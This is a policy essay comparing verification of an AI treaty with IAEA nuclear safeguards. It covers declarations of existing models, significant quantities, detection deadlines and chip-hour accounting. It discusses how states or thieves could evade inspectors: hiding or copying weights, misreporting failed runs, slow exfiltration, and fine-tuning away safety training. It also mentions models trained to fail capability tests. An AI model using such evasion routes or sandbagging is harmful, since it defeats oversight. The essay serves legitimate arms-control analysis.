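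With the same 5 per cent false-alarm rate and 95 per cent detection rate as in the plutonium example, the smallest omission inspectors could reliably detect would be 3.29 × 30 million, or about 100 million chip-hours, enough for a training run of 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 350 million chip-hours, or 40 per cent of the year's capacity, and the developer could hardly hide it among the other uses. Inspectors could therefore rule out the omission of one of the largest models, but not of one the size of DeepSeek-R1.

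To detect one omitted model of that size, inspectors would have to cut the total uncertainty to about 0.85 million chip-hours, or 0.1 per cent of capacity. That percentage is half what the IAEA expects at enrichment plants, where operators measure the material during processing. The inspectors would instead be reconstructing a past year's chip use from records that the developer wrote for other purposes.

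Even with better records, a developer could admit to a training run but falsely report that it had failed and that the results had been deleted. The chip-hours would balance exactly, and inspectors would still need to determine whether the model existed. A plutonium plant operator could similarly overstate its waste, but nuclear inspectors can ask to measure the waste. AI inspectors would have nothing to measure, whether the developer had deleted a failed model or had hidden a successful one and wiped the original drives.

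### One copy is enough

A state can also multiply a hidden model far more easily than hidden plutonium. If it leaves 8 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about one bomb, out of its first declaration, it will still have roughly 8 kilograms ten years later unless it diverts or produces more. If it hides a two-terabyte model on a drive, it can copy the model in under half an hour. If it copies every copy in each round, it will have 1,024 after ten rounds, in less than five hours. The amount it originally hid would not limit how many copies it could run, though running all 1,024 would take more than 10,000 chips.

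A small error is therefore tolerable in a plutonium declaration but not in a list of model copies. If inspectors can show that a state has hidden less than 8 kilograms of plutonium, they have achieved most of what the treaty needs. But if a list accounts for 9,999 of a model's 10,000 copies, the state can restore all 10,000 from the unlisted one. Inspectors need to determine whether the state has kept any undeclared copy of each model, and they can't do that with an estimate with an error range.

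Leaving a model out of a declaration is worse for the other parties than leaving out a copy of a declared model. They can test a model, prepare defences against it and learn to recognise its outputs only if they know it exists. Even an imperfect declaration is worth asking for, because it would limit how a state could surprise them.

### Hiding before the treaty starts

Negotiations over a major treaty take months or years, and a government that expected to give up a model could copy it as soon as talks began. Copying the model before the treaty took effect might not be a violation, in which case the state would break the rules only when it signed a declaration that left out the copy.

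Destroying evidence in advance is also easy. The South African president ordered the destruction of the weapons programme's documents on 17 March 1993, and officials finished on 23 March, the day before he announced that the programme had existed. Inspectors could still work from the enrichment plant's records and the uranium itself. For an AI model, the logs of who read and moved its files may be the only evidence of copying, and companies often delete such logs within months as routine practice.

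Negotiators could therefore agree, before settling anything else, that companies must preserve their chip schedules, storage logs and network records from that day on. This would cost little, and no one would have to reveal a secret until the treaty began. It would also make any later gap in the records suspicious. But the rule couldn't recover logs that companies had already deleted, and states could still falsify records held on their own machines.

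Some omissions would be honest mistakes. A company might find an old checkpoint on a contractor's server, or a backup that everyone had forgotten. If the treaty punished every late correction, the company would have reason to delete the file quietly, and inspectors would never learn who else had access to it. An amnesty period in which states could correct their declarations without penalty would remove that incentive.

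The IAEA has treated at least one late disclosure fairly leniently. In 2004, while making its first declarations under an Additional Protocol, South Korea revealed that its scientists had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium four years earlier without reporting it. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not formally find South Korea in non-compliance. The quantity was tiny, and the government had disclosed the enrichment before inspectors proved anything.

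Iraq illustrates the opposite risk, that a state allowed to correct its account indefinitely has reason to admit only what inspectors are about to discover. It submitted a draft of its "Full, Final, and Complete Declaration" in March 1996 and a final version that September, and was still amending it in August 1997. An amnesty for models would therefore need a closing date, perhaps six months after the treaty began, and would have to exclude anything inspectors had already asked about. It would help mainly with forgotten files. A state that had hidden a copy on purpose would gain little by confessing, because keeping the copy costs almost nothing and the chance of discovery is low.

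### What published drafts require

Neither published draft covers existing models in much detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement would count as post-training, with a limit of 10²³ operations per run. People could keep using the older models. The stated reason is that nobody can stop the use of models whose weights are already public, but governments can prevent large modifications.

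The treaty draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same limit for older models. The overlap is weak evidence of wider agreement because the two texts share much of their wording.

Both drafts require far more detail about chips. States would have 120 days to submit a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, including locations and serial numbers where available, and would update it every 90 days. Developers planning a new run above 10²² operations would submit their training code and an estimate of the computation, give inspectors supervised access to the data and hand over checkpoints on request. The articles on training and chips require nothing comparable for models finished before the agreement began.

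The draft agreement leaves existing models undeclared partly on purpose. It argues that the world should stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running would require controls on its use as well as on training. If existing models are safe enough to leave in use, there is less need to know who holds them. However, the draft's limits are based on the abilities of models from 2025, and the later an agreement began, the more capable the undeclared models would be.

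The limit on post-training also depends on knowing which models existed when the agreement began. Suppose a state secretly trains a model above the limit after that date and claims two years later that it already had the model. Without a list of models declared at the start, inspectors would have to disprove the claim from chip records, and the reconstruction above suggests that those records might not reveal a medium-sized run. A model missing from such a list would be evidence that the state had violated either the ban on new training or the duty to declare existing models.

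The drafts also define the post-training limit by the size of each run, with no rule on whether several runs on the same model count together. Ten runs of 9 × 10²² operations would each comply but would total nine times the limit. Inspectors could total the runs only if the declaration recorded how much training each model had already received and which models its holder had derived from it.

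## What a significant quantity of a model could be

Inspectors checking a declaration need to know how large an omission has to be before it matters. The IAEA uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it can no longer exclude the making of a nuclear explosive device. One significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235). For uranium below 20 per cent, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235 or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, which contain about 71 kilograms of uranium-235.

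### What the IAEA's numbers include

The values allow for material that a state would unavoidably lose while converting it to metal and machining the parts. The Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kilograms of plutonium, so a value of 8 kilograms leaves nearly 2 kilograms for losses.

A critical mass, unlike a significant quantity, is the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. It depends on the material's density, shape and enrichment, and on whether a reflector around it sends escaping neutrons back. Arms Control Wonk (2012) gives a critical mass of 28 kilograms for 90 per cent enriched uranium inside a thin beryllium reflector, and about 400 kilograms for 20 per cent enriched uranium. Those masses contain about 25 and 80 kilograms of uranium-235, but the IAEA sets the significant quantity at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for both enrichments.

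The number of significant quantities also jumps at 20 per cent enrichment. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, gives the example of 375 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent, which contains 75 kilograms of uranium-235. Further enrichment would turn it into about 80 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, or three significant quantities. If the enrichment is just below 20 per cent, the IAEA counts the same amount as only one.

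Inspectors plan their work around these values. At each facility they aim to do enough to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more during a material balance period. They also have a goal for how quickly to detect a diversion, but according to Heinonen (2017), a former head of IAEA safeguards, the agency gives more weight to quantity in practice.

Lowering the significant quantity would increase inspectors' workload at the store of 500 plutonium canisters. With a significant quantity of 8 kilograms, or four canisters, they have to measure 219 canisters for a 90 per cent chance of finding a diversion. With 4 kilograms, or two canisters, they would have to measure 342. At the example reprocessing plant, a lower value would not improve the measurements. The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect would still be 264 kilograms, which would count as 66 significant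 quantities instead of 33.

### The dispute over 8 kilograms

The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, attributes the difference from the IAEA's figure to assumptions about the adversary. Moore estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it also adopted 4 kilograms. The agency is chronically short of money, so any change would set off a political argument among its member states.

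Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, proposed a much larger cut, to 1 kilogram of plutonium and 3 of uranium-235. Writing for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, they estimated that the Nagasaki design with only 3 kilograms of plutonium would still yield about one kiloton, a twentieth of the original. In 1951 the United States tested devices containing 1 to 2 kilograms, also with yields of about a kiloton. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how large an explosion inspectors should try to prevent.

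They also described a fuel plant where 15 kilograms of plutonium a year stick to the equipment and the operator can measure this hold-up only to within 10 per cent. After five years the uncertainty reaches 7.5 kilograms, close to the IAEA's significant quantity. If a significant quantity were 1 kilogram, the uncertainty would exceed it within the first year, and inspectors would have to ask for a shutdown and clean-out four years sooner.

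Cochran and Paine reprint the responses. IAEA spokesman David Kyd acknowledged that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high, but said that member states set the benchmarks. He warned that the $68 million annual cost of inspections could easily double. In its formal reply, the agency said that repeated reviews, which took the cost of safeguards into account, had not justified a change. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the American government, favoured 4 kilograms or somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had led weapon design at Los Alamos, doubted that terrorists could build a bomb with so little material and thought announcing a lower standard would be a mistake.

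The values have stayed the same since 1977. When an American policy group called them "dangerously obsolete" in 2021, the IAEA replied that its methods could also detect diversions of less than one significant quantity (Al Jazeera's *Iran nuclear deal*). The critics have the stronger argument on physics, since a competent designer plainly needs less than 8 kilograms. But the agency uses the number to plan inspections, and a rough value can still be useful for that if governments will pay for the inspections it requires. A number for AI models could be equally rough, as long as it measured something inspectors could count.

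### One complete copy of a capable model

The simplest choice would be one complete copy of any model above a capability threshold, such as the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. This unit would measure whether a state has a dangerous ability at all. Additional copies wouldn't count as a larger quantity, since anyone with one copy can make more.

If a single file is the amount of concern, sampling hardly reduces the inspectors' work. Suppose one of 500 drives at a site holds a forbidden model. In the IAEA's sampling formula, D is then 1, and inspectors would have to read 450 drives for a 90 per cent chance of finding it. At a data centre with 100,000 drives, they would have to read 90,000.

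A holder could defeat the rule by keeping a model slightly below the threshold and improving it later. A little more training, better software tools, or more time to work on each problem might be enough. A holder could also combine two weaker models, using one to plan an attack and the other to write the code. Inspectors have no way to add up the abilities of two models as they would the plutonium in two stores.

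### A share of the weight file

A treaty could instead treat the loss of, say, a tenth of a model's weights as significant. This would measure how much of the model someone had copied. Ten such losses would add up to a complete model only if each came from a different part of the file. Inspectors could then treat slow copying much as the IAEA treats protracted diversion, the slow theft of many small amounts.

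Defining a significant quantity as a fixed share of the model's file would not work, because the model can be compressed. If the treaty set the limit at 30 per cent, someone could compress the model to a quarter of its size and take all of it without reaching the limit.

Derived models are even harder to cover. Suppose a military laboratory fine-tunes an open-weight model to find flaws in power-station software and saves the changes in an add-on file. That file may be less than 1 per cent the size of the full model, but it contains everything secret about the model, because anyone can download the rest. A share of the file could still serve as an alarm level for data leaving a facility, but it can't define when a partial copy becomes dangerous.

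### The computation used in training

Training computation measures the work that went into making a model, and most proposals with numerical limits use it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes limits on what models can do as preferable, but it limits computation because developers can estimate that before training, while nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities in advance.

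*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Four of them would make training illegal above a set limit, and these limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a factor of a thousand. The highest and lowest values in the plutonium dispute differ by only a factor of eight.

Operations add up within a training run, even one spread over many chips or several sites, and they keep adding up if a developer trains the same model further. But ten separate models trained with 10²³ operations each don't amount to one model trained with 10²⁴. Copying a model adds almost no operations, however many it took to train the original. Inspectors can't read the number of operations from the weights and would have to work it out from chip records.

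Some ways around a computation limit are easy to block. The draft agreement would count low-precision operations in full, so a developer couldn't shrink the total by using less exact arithmetic. Better methods are a more serious problem. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Developers can also distil a large model into a small one. Or they can let a model compute for longer on each question, and a limit on training computation would miss the resulting gain in ability.

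### Enough chips to do a stated harm

A weight file does nothing until someone runs it on chips. A treaty could therefore define a significant quantity as the number of chips needed to run enough instances of a model to cause a particular harm. This definition is the closest of the four to the IAEA's, because it measures what a state could do with its holdings. Inspectors can also count chips and add them up across sites.

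The smallest possible value is the number of chips needed to hold the model. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 1-terabyte weight file needs at least 13 of them.

The draft agreement's chip register would cover only clusters larger than 16 H100s. The limit counts operations per second and ignores memory, so the comparison with 13 depends on the chip being an H100. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the 1-terabyte model and leave 280 gigabytes for the text it is working on, so a state could run the model without declaring the chips. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would start regulating at higher levels, equivalent to roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s.

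The draft's 16-chip limit makes sense for stopping large training runs. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations, the level at which monitoring of training begins, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, the level at which training is banned. The draft would also allow an older model to run on 13 chips, since it leaves such models in use. But a 16-chip limit would be too high for a model that was dangerous just to run.

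Most harms would take more than one cluster of this size. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model could disable a region's electricity companies if 1,000 instances worked on their networks for 30 days. Testers find that 16 chips can run 50 instances at once. The attack would then need 20 groups of 16 chips, so the significant quantity for that harm would be 320 chips.

An attacker who could spend 90 days on the same work would need only about 107 chips. Advice on making a pathogen might need only one instance running for an afternoon, and the significant quantity would then be the 13 chips that hold the model. An attacker could also spread 320 chips over 20 unconnected sites, each at the draft's limit. The draft covers chips networked to work together, but inspectors would have to discover the connection.

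Inspectors would struggle to find 320 hidden chips in any case. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find data centres with at least about 10,000 H100s' worth of chips, if nobody is hiding them. A 100-chip facility fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate from production and ownership data that roughly a million AI chips have unknown owners. That would be about 3,000 significant quantities of 320 chips, compared with 33 in the plutonium example. Most of the million chips probably do ordinary work, and a chip count alone can't show whether any of them runs a forbidden model.

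### Why the number keeps falling

The figure of 13 chips holds only for one chip and one version of the file. Newer chips have more memory, and developers can compress the file:

| Memory per chip | Chips to hold the 1-terabyte file | Chips to hold it compressed to 500 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 80 GB (Nvidia H100) | 13 | 7 |
| 141 GB (Nvidia H200) | 8 | 4 |
| 288 GB (Nvidia Blackwell Ultra) | 4 | 2 |

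Two chips of the newest type in the table can hold a compressed model that needed 13 H100s in its original form. A treaty that regulated the running of this model would have to cover equipment that small companies and university departments own.

Training limits face similar pressure. According to the draft, if the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the smallest monitored cluster would have to shrink at the same rate to give the same protection. The limit would fall from 16 H100s to less than one within three years. After just over four years, an unmonitored training run of 10²² operations could produce a model as capable as one that needed 10²⁴ when the treaty began. The draft would restrict research into better algorithms partly for this reason. Koopmanschap and Barten add that developers are learning to train models over slow connections,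 so they could spread a run across several small facilities or consumer hardware.

The critical mass of plutonium at a given density, shape and reflector is the same as it was in 1945. Weapon designers can reduce the amount they need by compressing the metal, since doubling its density cuts the critical mass to a quarter, but only up to a limit. Cochran and Paine estimated in 1995 that the most skilled designers would need 1 kilogram for a one-kiloton explosion, about what the United States had already tested in 1951.

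Some thresholds for AI could rise instead. Once software companies have fixed the flaws a model can find, an attacker would need a better model or more instances of the old one to attack their products. Defences against a new pathogen take much longer to build, so biological thresholds would probably not rise in the same way.

### Who would choose the threshold

The IAEA's values came from an advisory group of technical experts, which submitted them in 1977 after several years of work. Cochran notes that the agency accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not requirements. The draft AI agreement would have a technical body propose changes to the limits on training and cluster size. The body's director-general could change the limits immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. The council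 would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

A capability threshold could divide the work in the same way. Governments would have to choose which harms the treaty covered and how much risk to accept. A technical group could then work out which test results indicated that a model could cause those harms. The drafters' objection to capability limits, that nobody can test a model before it exists, doesn't apply to finished models.

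For the attack on electricity companies, testers could build copies of typical company networks, measure how often the model broke in, and have human specialists attempt the same tasks for comparison. They would need many attempts. If a model succeeded in 12 of 20, its measured success rate would be 60 per cent with a standard error of 11 percentage points, which is too uncertain to determine whether the true rate was above a threshold of 50 per cent. With 400 attempts, the standard error would fall to about 2.4 points.

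Poor results are harder to interpret than good ones. A model might fail because the testers gave it unsuitable tools or instructions, or because its holder had trained it to fail. Testers would therefore need permission to train the model on similar tasks and see how quickly it improved. That is considerably more access than a state gives by answering questions about a model.

Testing could still understate what a model might do with better tools, so the treaty should set its threshold below the level at which experts expect harm. Cochran and Paine similarly argued that the significant quantity of plutonium should be well below the amount needed for a bomb, because a state can divert material from more than one place.

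The tests would also have to remain partly secret. For decades the American government classified the minimum amount of plutonium in a weapon, and later allowed its experts to say only that 4 kilograms was enough. If testers published their exact tasks, holders could train models to fail them, and in biology the tasks themselves might help an attacker. But a state is unlikely to accept a finding that its model is dangerous if it can't examine the test. Testers could publish the method and some retired tasks, and let specialists from both sides agree on the current ones in confidence.

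They would have to repeat this work regularly. The IAEA has kept its significant quantities unchanged for nearly fifty years, and the worst consequence so far is that critics think they are too high by a factor of two to eight. A training limit couldn't go unrevised that long, because better methods would weaken it every year. However, either the United States or China could veto a change.

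## How quickly a copied model must be detected

The IAEA also limits how long a diversion may go unnoticed. It starts from the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal components of a bomb. The IAEA pessimistically assumes that the state already has every factory it needs, has rehearsed with dummy components made of another material, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts. The estimate then depends mainly on the form of the material. Plutonium metal only needs shaping, but plutonium oxide first needs converting to metal, used fuel needs reprocessing, and low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment.

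The timeliness goal is the longest delay that the agency aims to allow between a diversion and its detection. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA wrote that detection times should correspond approximately to conversion times, and it set three goals:

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Oxides and other unirradiated compounds of the same materials | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
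| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched and natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals largely determine how often inspectors visit: roughly monthly for a store of separated plutonium, every three months for a pool of used fuel and once a year for low-enriched uranium. On these visits they look for abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, and they rely on the yearly material balance to find gradual diversion. Carlson and colleagues explain that the goals allow for the possibility that the state has hidden plants ready to process the material. If the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities, it may accept slower detection.

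The agency still uses the one-month goal. It stopped inspecting in Iran after Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. On 30 July it reminded Iran that verification of its highly enriched uranium was overdue, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). By November the delay had reached five months, according to Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). The agency can no longer detect a diversion early, but if inspectors regain access they can still measure the uranium and find out how much is missing.

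### Goals longer than the conversion time

Every goal in the table is at or above the top of the range it is supposed to match. The gap is widest for metal. Suppose inspectors visit every 30 days and a state needs 10 days to make its components. If the state takes the metal just after a visit, it will finish about 20 days before the next one. Even if it acted on a random day, it would have a two-in-three chance of finishing before the inspectors returned.

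Cochran called this gap puzzling, since he thought the conversion time for metal was about right. He calculated from wartime shipping records that Los Alamos must have made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He considered three weeks too long for oxides and other compounds, because chemists could turn a few significant quantities into metal within days. He also argued that a state with a large reprocessing plant could take separated plutonium from it without inspectors noticing, so the conversion time for that state should be the few weeks needed for compounds, even if the rest of its plutonium is still in used fuel.

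Part of the gap exists because conversion time leaves out transporting the material and assembling the weapon, which would add days. Money and politics also limit inspections, and Cochran notes that actual visits were less frequent than the goals implied. War on the Rocks recounts that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

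Cochran's other objection is harder to answer with more inspections. He thought even a month was too short for diplomacy, because the IAEA's staff would barely have time to write a report before the state had its bomb components. If he is right, detection can't reliably stop a state that has metal and a finished design. Inspectors would warn governments, which would have to decide beforehand how to respond.

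### From a copied file to harm

No official table of conversion times exists for AI models, but the same approach works. The copier has to move the file, find chips, load the model, remove its safeguards and use it. The durations below are for the 1-terabyte model from the earlier examples and the imagined attack on a region's electricity companies, which occupied 320 chips for 30 days. They are calculated from file sizes and chip speeds because no inspectorate has measured these steps.

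| Step | State that trained the model | Small group that stole it |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the file | 13 minutes on a ten-gigabit link | 22 hours on a 100-megabit line |
| Finding chips | No time, if it set them aside beforehand | Depends on the market |
| Loading the model | 13 minutes at ten gigabits a second | The same, with similar equipment |
| Removing safeguards | No time, if it kept a version without them | About 44 hours on 16 H100 chips |
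| Using it against the electricity companies | 30 days on 320 chips | 600 days on 16 chips |

Here, "safeguards" means the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, which a thief could undo by fine-tuning. The 44-hour figure is based on the assumptions that removing the safeguards takes 10²¹ operations, a tenth of the level at which the draft AI agreement would start monitoring training, and that the chips run at 40 per cent of full speed. The true figure could be much lower. A state that trained the model can skip this step by copying a checkpoint from before the safety training.

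For a state, using the model is by far the longest step. Everything before it takes under half an hour if the state has prepared, compared with at least a week for plutonium metal under similar assumptions. A state could shorten the attack to three days by increasing its chips to 3,200, provided the instances didn't have to wait for one another or for something to happen on the companies' networks.

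A small group's timetable depends on how quickly it can get chips. A group with only 16 would need 600 days for the attack, so it would do better to spend months looking for more. How long that takes depends on whether it can buy or rent them unnoticed. Renting is probably harder when chips are scarce, and in 2026 demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of chips to produce it, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If the group wanted advice on making a pathogen, finding 13 chips would take longer than any other step involving the model, though the laboratory work afterwards would take much longer.

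Some uses of a copied model are quick and cheap. In one test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. An attacker who did the same could strike before users received the update.

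### Why inspectors can't take a copy back

If inspectors discover that a state has taken 8 kilograms of plutonium, they can demand its return and weigh what comes back. If the state returns only 5 kilograms, they know that 3 are still missing. Even late detection can lead to recovery if the state has not yet used the material.

Suppose inspectors discover that a state copied a model yesterday, and the state surrenders the drive. The state may have copied the drive again before surrendering it, which would have taken minutes and left the file unchanged. Inspectors could rule that out only if they had watched the drive continuously since the first copy was made, and in that case they could have stopped the first copy too.

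A confession doesn't help much either, because the state can admit to one copy, delete it in front of inspectors and keep another. UK AISI makes a similar point about publishing the weights of dangerous models, which it says creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Fewer people hold a stolen model at first, but inspectors can't reverse the theft.

### Three deadlines

A copied model cannot be recovered, so a timeliness goal for models has to depend on what else inspectors and governments could still do. Their options differ at three points in the sequence.

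**During the transfer.** Until the file has left, somebody can still cut the connection or stop a person carrying a drive out of the building. Only detection at this stage can keep the copy from getting out. Sending the file takes 13 minutes on a ten-gigabit link, or under seven if the copier first compresses it to 500 gigabytes. No inspector could review an alarm, consult a superior and act in that time, so equipment would have to block the transfer automatically. If the state itself is the copier, its own staff control the connection, so somebody else would have to control the equipment. Limits on outgoing data would slow the transfer, as would inference verification, which checks that what leaves a data centre as ordinary output really is the model's output.

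If inspectors detect the copy before its holder has enough chips to run it, governments can still warn chip sellers and cloud companies, block exports, inspect suspected sites or order chips shut down. Inspectors might have months to detect a copy made by the small group planning the electricity attack. For a state that already has data centres, the deadline passes as soon as it makes the copy, unless inspectors also monitor what those data centres do. The number of chips needed for a given level of performance also falls over time. According to Epoch AI, by 2025 models that fit on consumer graphics cards were matching frontier performance from a year or less earlier.

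If inspectors detect the copy after the holder has chips but before it is used to cause harm, governments can still prepare for an attack. They can warn likely targets, have software companies fix the flaws the model is good at finding, restrict laboratory supplies or stock medicines. Other parties to the treaty could also impose sanctions or suspend their own obligations. All of this is easier if the holder's model was declared and tested beforehand.

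The usefulness of a warning depends on how quickly defenders can act. Clem Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). Both can be right about different targets, since a large software company can update its own servers within days, but many hospitals and electricity companies run old equipment that they can't easily take offline.

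Governments would also have to decide on their response in advance. Under a hypothetical treaty described in War on the Rocks, the United States and China would warn each other of large training runs and agree beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one. Agreeing beforehand would matter more for copied models than for training runs, which take months, because an attack using a copied model could easily end before governments finished debating their response.

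### How quickly a stolen model ages

A copied model keeps its abilities, but the advantage of having it shrinks as others obtain equally good models. If that happens quickly, a thief who takes a long time to get the file out may end up with a model no better than one anyone can download.

Open-weight models give some idea of the pace. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the best of them had lagged the best closed models by four months on average since January. It combined many benchmarks into one score per model. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which no closed model was clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI counted the open model as having caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-runs of the scoring.

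That test is generous, and the lag grew to six months when the researchers required the open model's score to be strictly higher. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 five months earlier. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

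The real lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but adds that some companies hosting open models may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap. For hacking, The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten. In October 2026 Epoch AI put it at six to seven. A range of four to eight months therefore seems reasonable for released models. A thief who took an unreleased model would probably stay ahead of open models for longer.

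By these figures, a slow enough leak hardly matters. Sending out the 1-terabyte file at 4 gigabytes a day would take 250 days, or about eight months, and by then a published model would probably be as good. The same is true of the 500-gigabyte version at 2 gigabytes a day. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on faster leaks. In nuclear safeguards, slow leaks do matter, because 150 grams of plutonium a week adds up to a bomb within about a year, and the first grams are still as useful as the last.

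A slow leak of a model matters little only because the same ability becomes public anyway, which is not reassuring if the ability is designing a pathogen. UK AISI describes the lag before similar abilities become available without safeguards as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses. A theft that takes 13 minutes deprives defenders of nearly all of that time, while one that takes eight months deprives them of very little.

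### What happens when a treaty stops the frontier

A treaty that halted the training of more capable models would also stop most of this ageing, because a stolen copy of the best existing model would stay among the best for as long as the halt lasted. The leak rate that inspectors can ignore would therefore fall. Over a ten-year halt, a copier could get the 500-gigabyte version out at 137 megabytes a day, about a fifteenth of the earlier rate. That amount could easily go unnoticed in the ordinary traffic of a data centre that serves millions of users.

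Under the draft AI agreement, open-weight developers would also catch up much more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model of early 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is above the draft's limit of 10²⁴. It estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 but labels that figure speculative. If methods kept improving threefold a year, the draft's figure, a developer who respected the limit could match GPT-5 after about 3.8 years. That is several times longer than the present lag, and the draft's restrictions on research would lengthen it further.

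A stolen copy might even improve during a halt, because its holder would already be breaking the treaty and would have little reason to obey its limits on further training.

A halt would also help defenders. If the frontier stopped advancing, they could use lawful copies of the same model to search for the flaws it can find, and they would have years instead of months to do so.

A long halt also removes the copier's reason to hurry. A state that steals a model in a fast-moving race has to use it within months or lose most of the advantage. Under a halt, it could store the copy for five years without running it, then load it in a crisis. Until then, inspectors would have no active chips or attacks to detect, and the warning before harmful use might shrink from years to less than an hour.

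## Accounting for chips and computing time instead of models

Running a copied model takes AI chips, which can't be copied, and each chip can run for at most 8,760 hours a year. The most detailed proposals for verifying an AI treaty therefore account for chips and their time, much as inspectors in Iraq tracked growth medium because they couldn't track bacteria. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre operator would have to show that, once inspectors have verified most of what the chips did, too few chip-hours remain for a violation. This approach, called compute accounting, needs one balance for the chips and another for their time.

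### Counting the chips

Chips can be accounted for like sealed canisters of plutonium. If a site begins the year with 100,000 chips, receives 5,000 and ships out 2,000, it should hold 103,000 at the end, and the operator has to explain any shortfall. Under the low-technology version of Scher and Thiergart's scheme, countries would declare their data centres and keep a register of the chips in them. Inspectors would check the identifiers on a random sample of chips, while cameras and controls at the gates would show whether anyone had moved chips between visits. Governments could set this up within about a year if they agreed to admit the inspectors.

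Suppose the operator of a 100,000-chip site has moved 1,000 chips to a hidden location and left dummies in their place. Inspectors would have to test 230 chips for a 90 per cent chance of finding a dummy, according to the IAEA's sampling formula. If the operator had moved 13 H100s, enough to hold a 1-terabyte model, inspectors would have to test more than 16,000 chips for the same chance.

### A balance of chip-hours

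The balance for the chips' time is:

capacity = verified uses + verified idle time + unexplained remainder

Capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period, so 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours a year. The unexplained remainder corresponds to material unaccounted for (MUF), and the other terms of the nuclear equation also have counterparts:

| Term | Plutonium | Chip-hours |
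|---|---|---|
| PB, inventory at the beginning | Plutonium left from the last period | Zero, because nobody can store unused hours |
| X, increases | Deliveries and new production | Capacity |
| Y, decreases | Shipments, measured waste and nuclear loss | Verified uses and verified idle time |
| PE, inventory at the end | Plutonium on hand | Zero |
| MUF | Book inventory minus physical inventory | Unexplained remainder |

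With no opening or closing stock, the equation reduces to X − Y. Inspectors can calculate X from the number of chips and the elapsed time, which is easier than measuring plutonium. Nearly all the uncertainty is in Y, because inspectors have to establish what the chips were doing and how much time that work required.

A discrepancy is harder to resolve without a closing inventory. When MUF at Tokai grew too large, the operator could clean out the plant and measure what came out. Chip time cannot be measured again after it has passed, so inspectors have to rely on records made at the time. An operator cannot save up unexplained hours, but can accumulate their results in a checkpoint.

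Idle time is easiest to verify when a chip has no power, since a meter can confirm that. A chip that is switched on but waiting for data still draws current, so inspectors would need other evidence that it was idle.

### Re-running declared work

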